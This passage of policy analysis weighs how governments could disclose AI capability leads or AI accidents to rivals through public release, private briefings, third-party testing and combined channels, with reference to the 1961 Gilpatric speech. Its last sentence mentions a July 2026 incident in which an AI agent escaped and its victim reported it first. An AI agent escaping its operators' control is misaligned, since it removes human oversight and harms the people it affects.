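Public release gives the best evidence of a lead, because the rival's engineers can try the model on their own problems. It also makes the capability easiest to copy, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, no one can withdraw them. It suits a lead that competitors will soon match anyway. It would be a poor way to reveal a military use, and it does not show what the state has kept for itself.

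A private briefing avoids the public humiliation that made Gilpatric's speech harder for Khrushchev to accept. It also lets a government share the details of an accident without helping hackers. But Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk. A briefing becomes more convincing if the visitors bring their own test problems and watch the system solve them. They could then judge its ability without receiving a copy of the model, although they could not be sure that no human experts were secretly helping. A single good result would also be little evidence of how often the system fails.

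Third-party testing is the most promising way to disclose safeguards, because a tester can examine a system that a rival must not access. However, it is hard to find a tester both sides trust. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models, but Britain is a close American ally. Chinese officials might believe the institute if it reported that an American model was dangerous, since that would embarrass an American company. They would have less reason to believe a report that a model was harmless. Both governments would find a joint American and Chinese team more credible, but each would worry about what the other's members learned. Tests would also have to be repeated often, because developers can change a model after it is tested and release a stronger one within months.

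The channels can support each other, as the Gilpatric speech and the NATO briefings did in 1961. To disclose a lead in AI, a state could publish a test score, have an outside body confirm how the test was run, and privately show its rival's experts a few harder tasks. After an accident, it would make more sense to warn the rival privately before publishing a report, so that the rival can check its own systems before criminals read it. This is possible only if the government learns of the accident before the public does. In the United States, companies run the systems, and in July 2026 the victim of an escaped agent was the first to report it publicly.
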